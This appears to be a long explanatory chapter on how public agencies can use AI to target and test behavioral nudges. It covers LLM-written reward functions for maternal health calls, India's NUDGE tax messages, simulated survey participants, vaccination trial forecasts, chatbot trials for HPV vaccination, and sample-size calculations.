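A restless bandit is designed to maximize its reward function. In ARMMAN's system, the reward is 1 for each week a mother listens and 0 for each week she does not, whoever she is. If officials want to favor a particular group, someone has to change the reward function, and few health workers can do that.

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had an LLM write the reward function. An official types a priority in ordinary English, and the LLM, a version of Google's Gemini, uses it and a list of the available data to write several reward functions as code. A simulation then shows which groups of mothers would benefit under each function. The LLM picks the one that best fits the official's request and uses it as the starting point for another round.

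Behari and colleagues tested 16 priorities in a simulation built on data from 7,668 mothers. They set the score for calling mothers at random to 0 and the score for a human-written reward function for the same priority to 1. The LLM's reward functions scored 0.93 on average, and the standard formula that treats all mothers alike scored 0.57. The researchers did not use the system to choose any real calls.

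An average score can hide important differences. For a request to favor older mothers, the human-written function valued a week of listening at 2.1 for the oldest group and 0.1 for everyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One of the LLM's final functions used 1.2 and 1, which favored the right group but gave it very little priority.

Vague requests caused other errors. One prompt was about mothers who had difficulty with technology, by which the researchers meant those who relied on their husband's or family's phone. The LLM's first version also included mothers who could not read and those who preferred evening calls. Its revised version included only mothers who used their husband's phone and had joined through certain organizations. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts check which groups benefit.

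### Two readings of "prioritize poorer mothers"

In a simplified example, a health worker has time to call two of four mothers. An official has asked the system to "prioritize poorer mothers," and the LLM has written a function that scores each mother by how many percentage points a call would raise her chance of listening next week, then triples the score if she counts as poor.

One version of the code counts a mother as poor if her household earns less than ₹10,000 a month, and another does so if it earns less than ₹2,000 per person.

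| Mother | Household income | People in household | Gain from a call | Score by household income | Score by income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | ₹8,000 | 2 | 20 | **60** | 20 |
| Bina | ₹9,000 | 6 | 15 | **45** | **45** |
| Chitra | ₹14,000 | 8 | 18 | 18 | **54** |
| Deepa | ₹25,000 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The health worker calls Asha and Bina if the code uses household income, but Chitra and Bina if it uses income per person. Both measures fit a reasonable reading of the request.

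The size of the bonus also matters. If the code multiplied the gain by 1.2 instead of 3, the scores by household income would be 24 for Asha, 18 for Bina, 18 for Chitra and 25 for Deepa. The health worker would then call Deepa and Asha, the same two mothers she would have called if the code gave the poor no priority.

The available data may determine which definition the system uses without anyone noticing. Mate and colleagues list income bracket and number of children among the details ARMMAN collects, but not household size. An LLM working from that list would probably use household income, and the official might never learn that there was another option. An agency should therefore ask the system to describe its definition in a sentence and to list some people who gain or lose a call because of it.

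### Fairness in targeting

Calling people in list order treats them all alike. A restless bandit algorithm chooses the calls that change the most behavior, so some people may never get a call. A mother who shares a phone and works long hours may be hard to reach every week, so the system could keep passing her over for someone easier to persuade. A rule that puts the neediest first would call her, even if the call probably wouldn't help much.

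An agency can calculate how much benefit it would give up by using a fairer rule. Suppose the flu agency's nurses can make 10,000 calls. Each call raises the chance of vaccination by 6 percentage points in the city and 3 points in rural areas, where clinics are farther away. Calling only city residents would add 600 vaccinations, while splitting the calls equally would add 450. An accountable official, not whoever writes the reward function, should then decide whether equal access is worth giving up 150 vaccinations. The smaller effect in rural areas is also a reason to consider a mobile clinic.

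Officials often have several priorities, and these can conflict. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a request to favor two groups can lead to very different formulas. Adding a bonus for each group gives some priority to anyone in either group, while multiplying the two conditions gives priority only to people in both. A request to favor one group can also harm another that nobody mentioned. In the paper's simulations, an LLM's function for prioritizing people with low incomes reduced the benefit to highly educated people.

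One solution is to let the LLM propose many reward functions but not choose among them. A separate program scores each function on every priority, and the official using the system picks a rule for combining the scores. For example, one function might score 90 for low-income mothers and 10 for older mothers, while another scores 45 for each. Adding the scores favors the first function, 100 to 90. Comparing only the scores of the worst-off group favors the second, 45 to 10. The official still has to make a difficult choice, but she can see the tradeoff and explain her decision.

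ARMMAN also limits the harm that a poor choice can do. Every mother still gets the automated messages, and any mother can request a live call for free by ringing the program and hanging up. The flu agency could likewise text everyone and let people ask for a nurse's call, using the algorithm only to allocate the remaining calls. The agency should use sensitive data such as poverty or age to offer help and never to apply pressure, partly because EU law bans some AI systems that exploit such vulnerabilities.

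### India's NUDGE tax campaign

India's tax department uses data analytics to find people who may owe money. Its NUDGE campaign (Non-intrusive Usage of Data to Guide and Enable) flags tax returns that seem to leave out income or assets, or to claim too many deductions. The taxpayers then receive messages asking them to review their returns and mentioning possible penalties. Official descriptions refer to "advanced risk analysis" and do not mention an LLM.

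In early official results, the department reported that 24,678 taxpayers had revised their returns and disclosed foreign assets worth ₹29,208 crore (about 292 billion rupees). The tax due on those assets would have been much less.

The campaign has since grown. The Pioneer's *CBDT's NUDGE campaign yields Rs 9,494 Cr in additional tax* (2026) reports figures that a finance minister gave parliament in August 2026. Over two years, taxpayers filed 12.5 million updated or revised returns and paid an additional ₹9,494 crore (about 95 billion rupees) in tax. The average was about ₹7,600 per return, which suggests most of the corrections were small.

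It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the money the messages brought in, because the department reported no control group. Suppose the department messages all 100,000 people it flags, and 20,000 revise their returns. If 14,000 of them would have done so anyway, because an accountant found the mistake or they were afraid of an audit, the messages caused only 6,000 revisions, but the official count would still be 20,000. Comparing flagged taxpayers with unflagged ones would not help, because the department flagged people who seemed to have more to correct.

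According to The Pioneer, the minister listed searches, reassessments, penalties and prosecutions alongside NUDGE as ways the department was trying to increase compliance. Free Press Journal's *Income Tax Disclosure Scheme Opens August 16* (2026) describes a program, open until December 31, that lets small taxpayers declare certain foreign assets by paying tax or a fixed fee. In October, Webindia123's *Income Tax Department nudges taxpayers holding undisclosed foreign properties* (2026) reported that the department was urging people to use it. Future results will be even harder to interpret, because someone who comes forward now may be responding to the department's message, the program's terms or the deadline.

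The department could solve much of this problem by messaging a random half of the flagged taxpayers and waiting a month before contacting the rest. The difference between the two halves during that month would be the effect of the messages, and everyone flagged would still get a message.

It should also check whether the corrections are right. Some of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. An anxious taxpayer might give up a deduction she was entitled to, and the official total would count her payment as a success.

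### Whether a warning about penalties is a nudge

On a narrow reading, a message about tax penalties is a nudge because it changes no costs. It only informs the taxpayer of penalties that were already law.

But the message works largely because of the penalty. The taxpayer also learns from it that the department has looked at her return, which makes her think she is more likely to be caught. Nudges are also meant to be easy to avoid. Deleting the message is easy, but a taxpayer with hidden income risks a penalty if she ignores the request in it, so "enforcement warning" is a more accurate name. The disclosure program is even further from a nudge, since its special terms change what people pay.

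An enforcement warning can be legitimate, because people have a legal duty to file correct returns and a chance to fix a mistake is gentler than an immediate investigation. But the warning has to be true, and if the department doesn't intend to follow up, it is making a false threat.

The flu agency should not use NUDGE's results to predict its own, because people who ignore its reminders and skip a flu shot don't pay a fine.

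## Testing drafts on simulated people

India's tax department learned how people would respond to its messages by sending them. An agency can show drafts to a focus group first, but recruiting people, running the sessions and revising the text can take months, according to GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026). Few agencies could test twenty drafts that way. Simulated people respond almost immediately and cost little, and agencies can use them to test drafts without showing the bad ones to the public.

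Governments sometimes publish bad drafts. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a British lockdown poster from January 2021. It showed women home-schooling, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

### How to make a synthetic participant

The simplest way to make an LLM answer as a given person might is to put a profile in the prompt. In the usual procedure, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), researchers give the LLM someone's age, gender and education, show it one version of an experiment, and ask how this type of person would respond. The flu agency could describe a 34-year-old woman who works nights and skipped last year's shot, add the draft text, and ask whether she would book a shot. To estimate the text's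 effect, the agency would run thousands of such profiles with and without the text and take the difference between the two booking rates.

A more demanding method gives the model a record of what real people have said. In a project described in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's answers to a long-running national survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is relative to people's own consistency, so if someone repeats 80% of her answers, her agent gets about 68% of the full set right.

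Detailed personal data may add less than this suggests. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used 19 smaller studies to compare people with their "digital twins", LLMs given extensive information about one individual. Across 164 outcomes, the twins predicted that individual's responses only slightly better than a generic persona did, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

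Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on data about how people behaved. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and found that it made simulations more accurate, even for studies the model had never seen. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments. They wrote that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that the methods behind this claim have drawn pointed criticism.

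### Singapore's Echo

GovTech's own tool, Echo, lets an official paste in a draft announcement and see how personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans react to it. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups, so their reactions trace back to opinions citizens have expressed. Echo also reviews pictures, which might have helped with the British poster.

GovTech tried Echo on a sample budget announcement about the Progressive Wage Credit Scheme. The government would add $2 billion over three years to help employers fund raises for workers earning up to $3,000 a month. A persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another persona, the "critical intellectual", asked what would be different once the three years of funding ended.

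The two objections call for different responses. A clearer account of what employers receive, and when, might satisfy the business owner. The other objection is about the policy itself, so rewording the draft can't resolve it, and someone has to take it to the officials who designed the scheme.

GovTech describes the personas' output as "hypotheses, not conclusions", and says it aims to make focus groups sharper, not to hold fewer of them. Personas built on last year's transcripts have no information about, for example, a clinic that closed last month, so they may miss citizens' current worries. If no persona objects to a draft, that is weak evidence that no citizen will.

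Echo does not forecast how many people will act on a message. Many other uses researchers have proposed for synthetic participants depend on such a forecast.

### Two vaccination trials, simulated

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of this kind on two completed trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. Both trials used official records to determine who got vaccinated.

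The Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment paid 200 kronor (about $24) for getting a first dose, three were nudges, such as an information quiz, and the fifth left out reminders. The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to one of four short videos. One video was a placebo, one gave a health message, and two promised about $3 or $10 to people who got vaccinated within six weeks.

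Batistoni and colleagues set aside 60% of the participants in each trial as the benchmark. Another 20% served as a pilot, standing in for the small trial an agency might run first. They then simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The open-weight models went through four training protocols:

- as released, with no further training
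- fine-tuned on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys
- fine-tuned on the pilot
- fine-tuned on the other studies and then on the pilot

GPT-4o was used only in its released form. For each participant, the model received a description of the trial, the person's profile and the assigned treatment, and estimated the probability that the person would get vaccinated.

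The table shows each model's forecast for the Swedish payment, which raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the benchmark group. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across all the treatments in a trial, in percentage points.

| Basis for the forecast | Effect of the Swedish payment (actual: 4.7) | Typical error, Sweden | Typical error, Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
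| Open-weight models as released | 0.2, 0.5, 5.7, 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 4.2 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Other studies | 45.1, 20.0, 8.1, −5.0 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Pilot | 1.6, 1.6, 2.5, 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Other studies, then pilot | 0.9, 0.9, 3.2, 4.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| The pilot's own result, no model | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Assuming no effect, no model | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

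Without pilot data, the models were unreliable. Their predicted vaccination rates for a treatment group were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points. The models fine-tuned on other studies produced four very different predictions of the same payment's effect. If the flu agency had used one of them to plan a similar payment to its 2 million adults, it could have planned for 900,000 extra vaccinations or 100,000 fewer, depending on the model.

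These models' predictions depended far too much on wording. In three of the four models, the text of the treatment accounted for 61 to 72% of the variation in predictions, compared with 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated among real participants. This is a serious weakness in a tool for comparing drafts, which differ only in their wording.

Fine-tuning on the pilot made the simulated people look much more realistic, and most of the predicted vaccination rates were off by no more than chance alone would produce. But the models had mainly copied the pilot. In the pilot, the Swedish payment raised vaccination by 1.6 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 2.6 after, and the models' estimates ranged from 1.6 to 2.8. The pilot had underestimated the effect by chance, so the models underestimated it too.

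In Ghana, the pilot was even less reliable because it had only ten or eleven villages per treatment. The larger payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the benchmark villages. Because the prompts named each village, the models fine-tuned on the pilot learned which villages had high vaccination rates. This improved their predictions for people from the pilot villages but gave them almost no help with people from other villages.

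The last two rows of the table are forecasts made without AI: one uses the pilot's result, and the other assumes that no treatment has any effect. Batistoni and colleagues could not distinguish the pilot-tuned models' errors from those of these two forecasts. Some models scored better in Ghana, but the benchmark there is so noisy that even a forecast of the true effects could have shown a typical error of up to 14.3 points. For the same reason, the trials cannot prove that the models learned nothing about the treatments, but they do show that an agency with a pilot had no good reason to prefer the model's forecast to the pilot's own figures.

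Without pilot data, GPT-4o put the Swedish payment's effect at 4.2 points, and one open-weight model came close on all three Ghanaian treatments. Both models came out after the trials' results, which may have been in their training data. GPT-4o's figure matches the published estimate for the whole trial, not the 4.7 points in the benchmark group. However, another model family, OLMo 2, failed to reproduce the Swedish paper's results even though the paper is in its training data.

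### Predictions as a supplement to a real trial

Synthetic participants could also supplement real ones in a trial, where errors matter less. Researchers record real outcomes for some participants, use a model to predict the rest, and correct the predictions using the recorded group. The correction prevents a poor model from biasing the result, and a good model makes the result more precise, as adding participants would. Hullman and colleagues consider this kind of statistical calibration a sounder basis for testing a hypothesis than treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones.

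In the Swedish trial, the gain closely followed a simple formula:

effective sample size ÷ actual sample size = 1 / (1 − 0.75 × r²)

Here r measures how well the predictions track real outcomes after the usual statistical adjustments, and 0.75 is the share of participants whose outcomes the researchers treated as unknown. If r is 0.36, adding the predictions makes the sample as informative as one 11% larger. To make it as informative as a sample twice its size, r would have to be about 0.82.

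The best gain in Sweden was 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 participants. It came from four questions about attitudes to vaccination, and an ordinary logistic regression on the same questions did nearly as well. In Ghana, where the questionnaire had no such questions, Batistoni and colleagues could not distinguish any gain from zero. They calculated that spreading the recorded participants across more villages would have helped as much as recording 2.7 times as many people. The flu agency should therefore get its trial design right before paying for a model to improve the estimates.

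### Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

An effect is the difference between two rates, and a simulation can get both rates nearly right and the difference wrong. Suppose 30% of adults get a flu shot without a text message and 31.4% get one with it, an effect of 1.4 points. A simulation that gives 31% for both groups is within 1 point on each rate, but it puts the effect at zero. Another simulation that gives 50% and 51.4% gets the effect exactly right, even though both rates are 20 points too high.

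Even a model that predicts individuals well may not be able to tell which draft works better. Whether someone gets vaccinated depends mostly on who she is and what she already thinks, so a model can predict most people's behavior without using the draft at all.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulations. They used three small LLMs to imitate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate messages. The LLMs' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of two standard regressions. Their predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' predictions.

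Trying to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose between prompts using only the control group, as an agency without trial results would have to. The prompt that matched individuals best made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 cases. With one model, the average error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

The errors were larger for behavior than for attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with acting on it among real participants (0.11), but among simulated ones the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and higher with the others. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted effect on beliefs fell, while the predicted effect on action showed no consistent pattern. A simulated adult who agrees with a flu text is therefore more likely to book an appointment than a real adult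 who agrees with it.

### Why other studies find that LLMs forecast well

The best-known favorable result comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. An earlier version is often cited as Hewitt and colleagues (2024). The researchers collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, at about 0.85 according to Hullman and colleagues, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

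The type of outcome measured explains this better than exposure to published results does. Survey experiments mostly ask people what they think after reading something, and LLMs are best at answering questions about a text, whereas Batistoni and colleagues studied whether people went to a clinic. Exposure is not the explanation, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

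Predictions can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off in size. If three messages add 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is double the true effect. GPT-4 overestimated effects by about that much, according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. With an error that large, the flu agency would expect 56,000 extra vaccinations from a text that produces 28,000. The United Arab Emirates' simulated pretests had the same problem.

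Pooling many experiments makes forecasting look easier than it is for one agency. Across 70 studies on different topics, some treatments have much larger effects than others, and a model can score well by telling them apart. The flu agency's drafts, by contrast, are all short reminders about the same shot. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, are closer to the agency's task. In 15 of them, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations between predicted and actual effects, though expert forecasters did no better.

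LLMs have also done fairly well at forecasting field experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on 276 experiments in economics, and their predictions were about 78% accurate, according to *The AI interviewer*. The models were less accurate on topics such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

For an agency, the most worrying errors are simulated effects that real people would not show. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that used LLMs to repeat 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Many of the nudges in DellaVigna and Linos's government trials had almost no effect, so a tool that nearly always predicts one will mislead an agency about many of its drafts.

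### Tests of the newest models

Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and other models that are also well behind the best now available. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models read the plans economists had filed before running their trials and forecast the size of each effect. They could not have seen the results, which all came out after their training data ended. On 1,459 questions from 36 papers, the forecasts were much better than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. More capable models seemed to do better, though fewer results were available to test the most recent ones.

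This is the best evidence against extending Batistoni and colleagues' pessimism to current models. The method also differs, since the models forecast effects directly from a trial plan instead of imitating participants one by one. The flu agency could ask a model for the same kind of forecast and treat it as it would an expert's guess. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combined LLM and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so staff should write down their own guesses before they see the model's. The agency still can't tell from a good average over 36 papers how far off the forecast for its own text will be.

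Recent models still have trouble simulating participants one by one. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared Chiron, a model built to predict behavior, with four general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 15 studies. The general models got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time, against 90.5% for Chiron. When people had shown no effect, the general models correctly predicted none in only 2 to 5 comparisons, and Chiron did so in 14. However, Chiron detected only 20 real effects, while the general models detected 29 to 31.

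More reasoning did not help much in a test closer to website design. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated where users would click first. The agreement between GPT-5.2's ranking of the options and the human ranking was 0.30 with reasoning and 0.27 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agency should not rely on simulated clicks to decide where to put the button on its booking page.

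*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge their size. The paper therefore recommends using simulations to identify treatments worth testing on people.

### What a simulated test may decide

The flu agency can remove or question a draft based on a simulated test, as long as a person can check the reason. If a persona's reply includes a question about whether "free" covers people without insurance, an editor can reread the draft, see that the answer is missing, and add it. If the reply for a persona who works nights includes the point that every appointment is during the day, the editor should pass that on to whoever sets the clinic hours.

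Low predicted uptake is a weaker reason to drop a draft, but the agency may still have to use it because a field trial can't test twenty texts at once. The agency can use the simulated ranking to help choose six, including one that ranked near the bottom. If that text does as well as the others, the agency will know not to trust the ranking next year. A person also has to screen the drafts on other grounds, since a ranking by predicted uptake could put the fear appeal first.

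| Decision | What the simulated test can contribute | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this draft confusing or offensive? | Likely objections | An editor, then real readers |
| Which drafts go into the field trial? | A rough ranking | Staff judgment, with one low-ranked draft included |
| Does a group have no objections? | Nothing, if its personas are silent | Talking to people in that group |
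| How many extra vaccinations should the budget assume? | A guess that is probably too high | Past government trials, then the agency's own |
| Which text goes to 2 million people? | Nothing | The field trial |

The final decision matters too much to leave to a simulation. If one text raises the vaccination rate by 1.4 points and another by 0.5, choosing the wrong one means 18,000 fewer vaccinations. A model that picks the better text 80% of the time would still choose wrongly in one of every five campaigns, and nobody would find out, because the agency would have no group that received the other text.

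If a supplier says its simulated people are accurate enough to replace a trial, the agency should ask for their forecasts of real behavior change in past trials, recorded before the results were known. It should then check whether those forecasts were more accurate than assuming no effect. Showing that the simulated people answer surveys like real people is not enough.

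## Running a field trial that shows whether the AI helped

A supplier may also offer results from a trial on real people, which is much better evidence than a simulation. Such a trial may still not show whether the AI helped, because the result depends on what the comparison group received, what the researchers measured and how long they waited to measure it. Two trials of chatbots that promote vaccination against HPV (human papillomavirus, which causes almost all cervical cancer) differ on all of these points, and their results seem to contradict each other.

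### Two chatbot trials with different results

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 180 school classes in China. Parents in half of the classes, chosen at random, got a chatbot for two weeks. It ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. The other parents got usual care, meaning whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already under way. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls. After two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the usual care group.

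The other trial took place online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomly assigned 1,297 parents to no message, official written materials, or one of two versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. The parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months. Compared with no message, the written materials raised this rating by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48, and a version with shorter, chattier replies by 0.33. By day 45, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions, while the written materials still had a modest one. None of the three increased the number of vaccinations parents reported.

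| | China | US, UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Usual local promotion | No message, or official written materials |
| Main outcome | A recorded shot or a reported booking | Stated likelihood of vaccinating |
| Follow-up | Two weeks | Same day, then 15 and 45 days |
| Contact | A link to the chatbot every four days | One session of at least three minutes |
| Recruitment | Through class teachers in ten schools | Paid volunteers from online survey panels |
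| Setting | Parents pay; under 5% of young girls vaccinated | About 60% of US adolescents vaccinated |

### Why the two results are compatible

The control group in the Chinese trial received almost nothing. Coordinators sent parents the chatbot link every four days, so each message was also a reminder about the vaccine. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders alone may have raised interest. Sending a link to an official leaflet on the same schedule might have worked just as well, but the trial didn't test this.

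Sehgal and colleagues gave one group such a leaflet, and that comparison changed their conclusion. Without that group, they could have reported that a three-minute chat makes hesitant parents much more willing to vaccinate. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026).

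Even a leaflet can be a weak comparison if people barely read it. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), an earlier version of the Sehgal paper, describes another HPV trial in which parents had to spend only one minute with a brochure but spent an average of twelve with a chatbot. The chatbot raised intentions by about 4 points out of 100 more than the brochure, but the extra time could explain the difference. Sehgal and colleagues required at least three minutes with either. This probably favored the leaflet, since few parents would read a government web page for that long without being paid.

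The outcomes also measure different things. Of the 92 successes in the Chinese chatbot group, 75 were bookings and only 17 were vaccinations. The usual care group had 24 bookings and 1 vaccination. The gain was about 1.2 percentage points for vaccinations alone, compared with 5.3 for bookings and vaccinations combined. Hou and colleagues had a good reason to count bookings, because the wait for the vaccine that parents preferred could be six months or more. But they checked only the vaccinations against official records and relied on parents' reports for the bookings. The trial ended too early to show how many of those bookings led to a shot.

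Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in vaccinations in the other trial, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect on them. Their groups averaged about 324 parents, and reliably detecting a gain as small as the one in actual vaccinations in China would have taken around 700 per group. Even if the chatbot had worked equally well in both trials, they might have missed the effect.

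The parents were also in different situations. In China, 74% of the chatbot group were already willing to vaccinate their daughters before the trial, although hardly any girls of that age had been vaccinated. The chatbot improved parents' knowledge but did not make them more willing to vaccinate or more confident in the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the usual care group. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents take the next step. In the United States, many willing parents had already had their children vaccinated, so a trial restricted to unvaccinated children was bound to recruit more reluctant parents. This fits Saccardo and colleagues' finding that reminders help most when people are already inclined to act.

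The Chinese trial therefore supports offering a chatbot, with reminders, where many people want a vaccine and nobody has helped them get it. In the other trial, a short chat changed hesitant parents' intentions no more than a good leaflet did. Neither trial shows whether a chatbot gets more people vaccinated than an ordinary reminder with a link. Newer models may do better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but a trial would need to compare them with the same kind of reminder to show it.

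### Comparisons that randomization does not protect

The trial closest to the flu agency's plans has a more basic weakness. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a flu vaccine chatbot to 45 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. Within three months, 15 of them had a flu shot, versus 8 of 55 in the comparison group. Everyone who reported a shot could produce a receipt, so the outcome is reliable.

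The comparison group, however, came from a separate study of health behavior. People who agree to try a flu chatbot may already be more interested in getting a flu shot. The chatbot group also got an extra phone survey with questions about vaccination, which may have worked as a reminder. The sample was so small that the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one, and Wang and colleagues call for a full-size randomized trial.

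The same problem can arise inside a randomized trial. The Chinese chatbot let parents choose between two personas, an expert and a nurse. Among parents who used the nurse, 9.6% reached the main outcome, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective, but the parents who tried it may have been keener to begin with. To find out which persona works better, an agency has to assign them at random.

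### Human-written flu texts as the benchmark

The flu agency has evidence of what a good text can achieve without AI. In the fall of 2020, US researchers ran two megastudies that compared many flu texts written by behavioral scientists.

One field trial tested whether 19 sets of text messages increased flu shots among 47,306 patients with an upcoming doctor's appointment. In the group that got only the usual appointment reminder, 42% had a flu shot at the appointment or in the three days before it. The texts raised that rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The differences among the 19 sets were small enough to be due to chance.

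The other trial was much larger. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy customers to get one of 22 text reminders or no text. Over three months, the reminders raised vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Among customers who got no text, 29.4% got a flu shot at Walmart, close to the flu agency's 30%, according to The Communication Initiative's *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*.

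The best reminder was two plain texts sent three days apart, the second telling customers that a flu shot was "waiting for you at Walmart". It raised vaccination by 2.9 points. Neither experts nor lay people predicted it would win, so an official who picks the draft that looks most promising may well pick the wrong one. The agency could borrow this wording if its clinics have the doses.

The winning text's measured effect is probably a little too high, because the best of 22 results is likely to have been helped by luck, a problem known as the winner's curse. Milkman and colleagues corrected for this and put the effect at 2.7 points. In the smaller megastudy, where each text went to far fewer people, the same kind of correction reduced the best result from 4.6 points to 2.8.

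Both megastudies also counted only some vaccinations, so, as at UCLA Health, part of the gain may come from people who just changed where they got their shot. The agency should therefore keep 1.4 points as its budget estimate. But a fair benchmark for judging an AI-written text is a human-written text that raises vaccination from 30% to about 32%.

### How many people the trial needs

A trial needs enough people for a real difference to stand out from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. They also usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about:

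n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people vaccinated in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a comparison of 30% with 32%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2176 = 0.4276. Dividing by 0.02² gives 1,069, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 8,400.

| Comparison | Vaccination rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
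| Good text against no text | 32% and 30% | 8,400 |
| Average government nudge against no text | 31.4% and 30% | 17,000 |
| AI draft against human draft, 1 point better | 33% and 32% | 34,400 |
| AI draft against human draft, half a point better | 32.5% and 32% | 137,000 |
| AI draft against human draft, a fifth of a point better | 32.2% and 32% | 855,000 |

Detecting a difference one quarter the size takes about sixteen times as many people, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. This makes it very hard to show that an AI wrote a better text, even when it is fairly easy to show that the text works. With about 30,000 people per text, the larger megastudy could reliably distinguish two texts only if their effects differed by at least about 1.1 points, and its best-performing text beat the average one by 0.9 points.

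These numbers are a reason for officials to be skeptical when a supplier claims that its AI writes better messages. Suppose a supplier tested an AI-written text on 1,000 people and a human-written one on another 1,000. The measured difference would have to reach about 4.1 points to be statistically significant. If the true advantage is half a point, any significant result in the AI's favor would exaggerate it at least eightfold, much as small trials published in journals exaggerated the effects of nudges.

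A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence that the AI text is as good as the human one. An agency may be satisfied with an AI text that only matches the human one, because it can get the AI version quickly in six languages. It still has to decide how much worse the AI text can be and remain acceptable. Showing that the AI text is at most half a point worse takes nearly as many people as showing that it is half a point better.

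Assigning whole clinics or schools instead of individuals increases the required sample size further, because people in the same place tend to behave alike. Hou and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of parents per class and ICC measures how similar parents in the same class are. With 11 parents and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.5. If the flu agency assigned clinics with 500 patients each, even an ICC of 0.01 would multiply the required sample by about 6. Texts go to individuals, so the agency can avoid this increase by assigning individuals.

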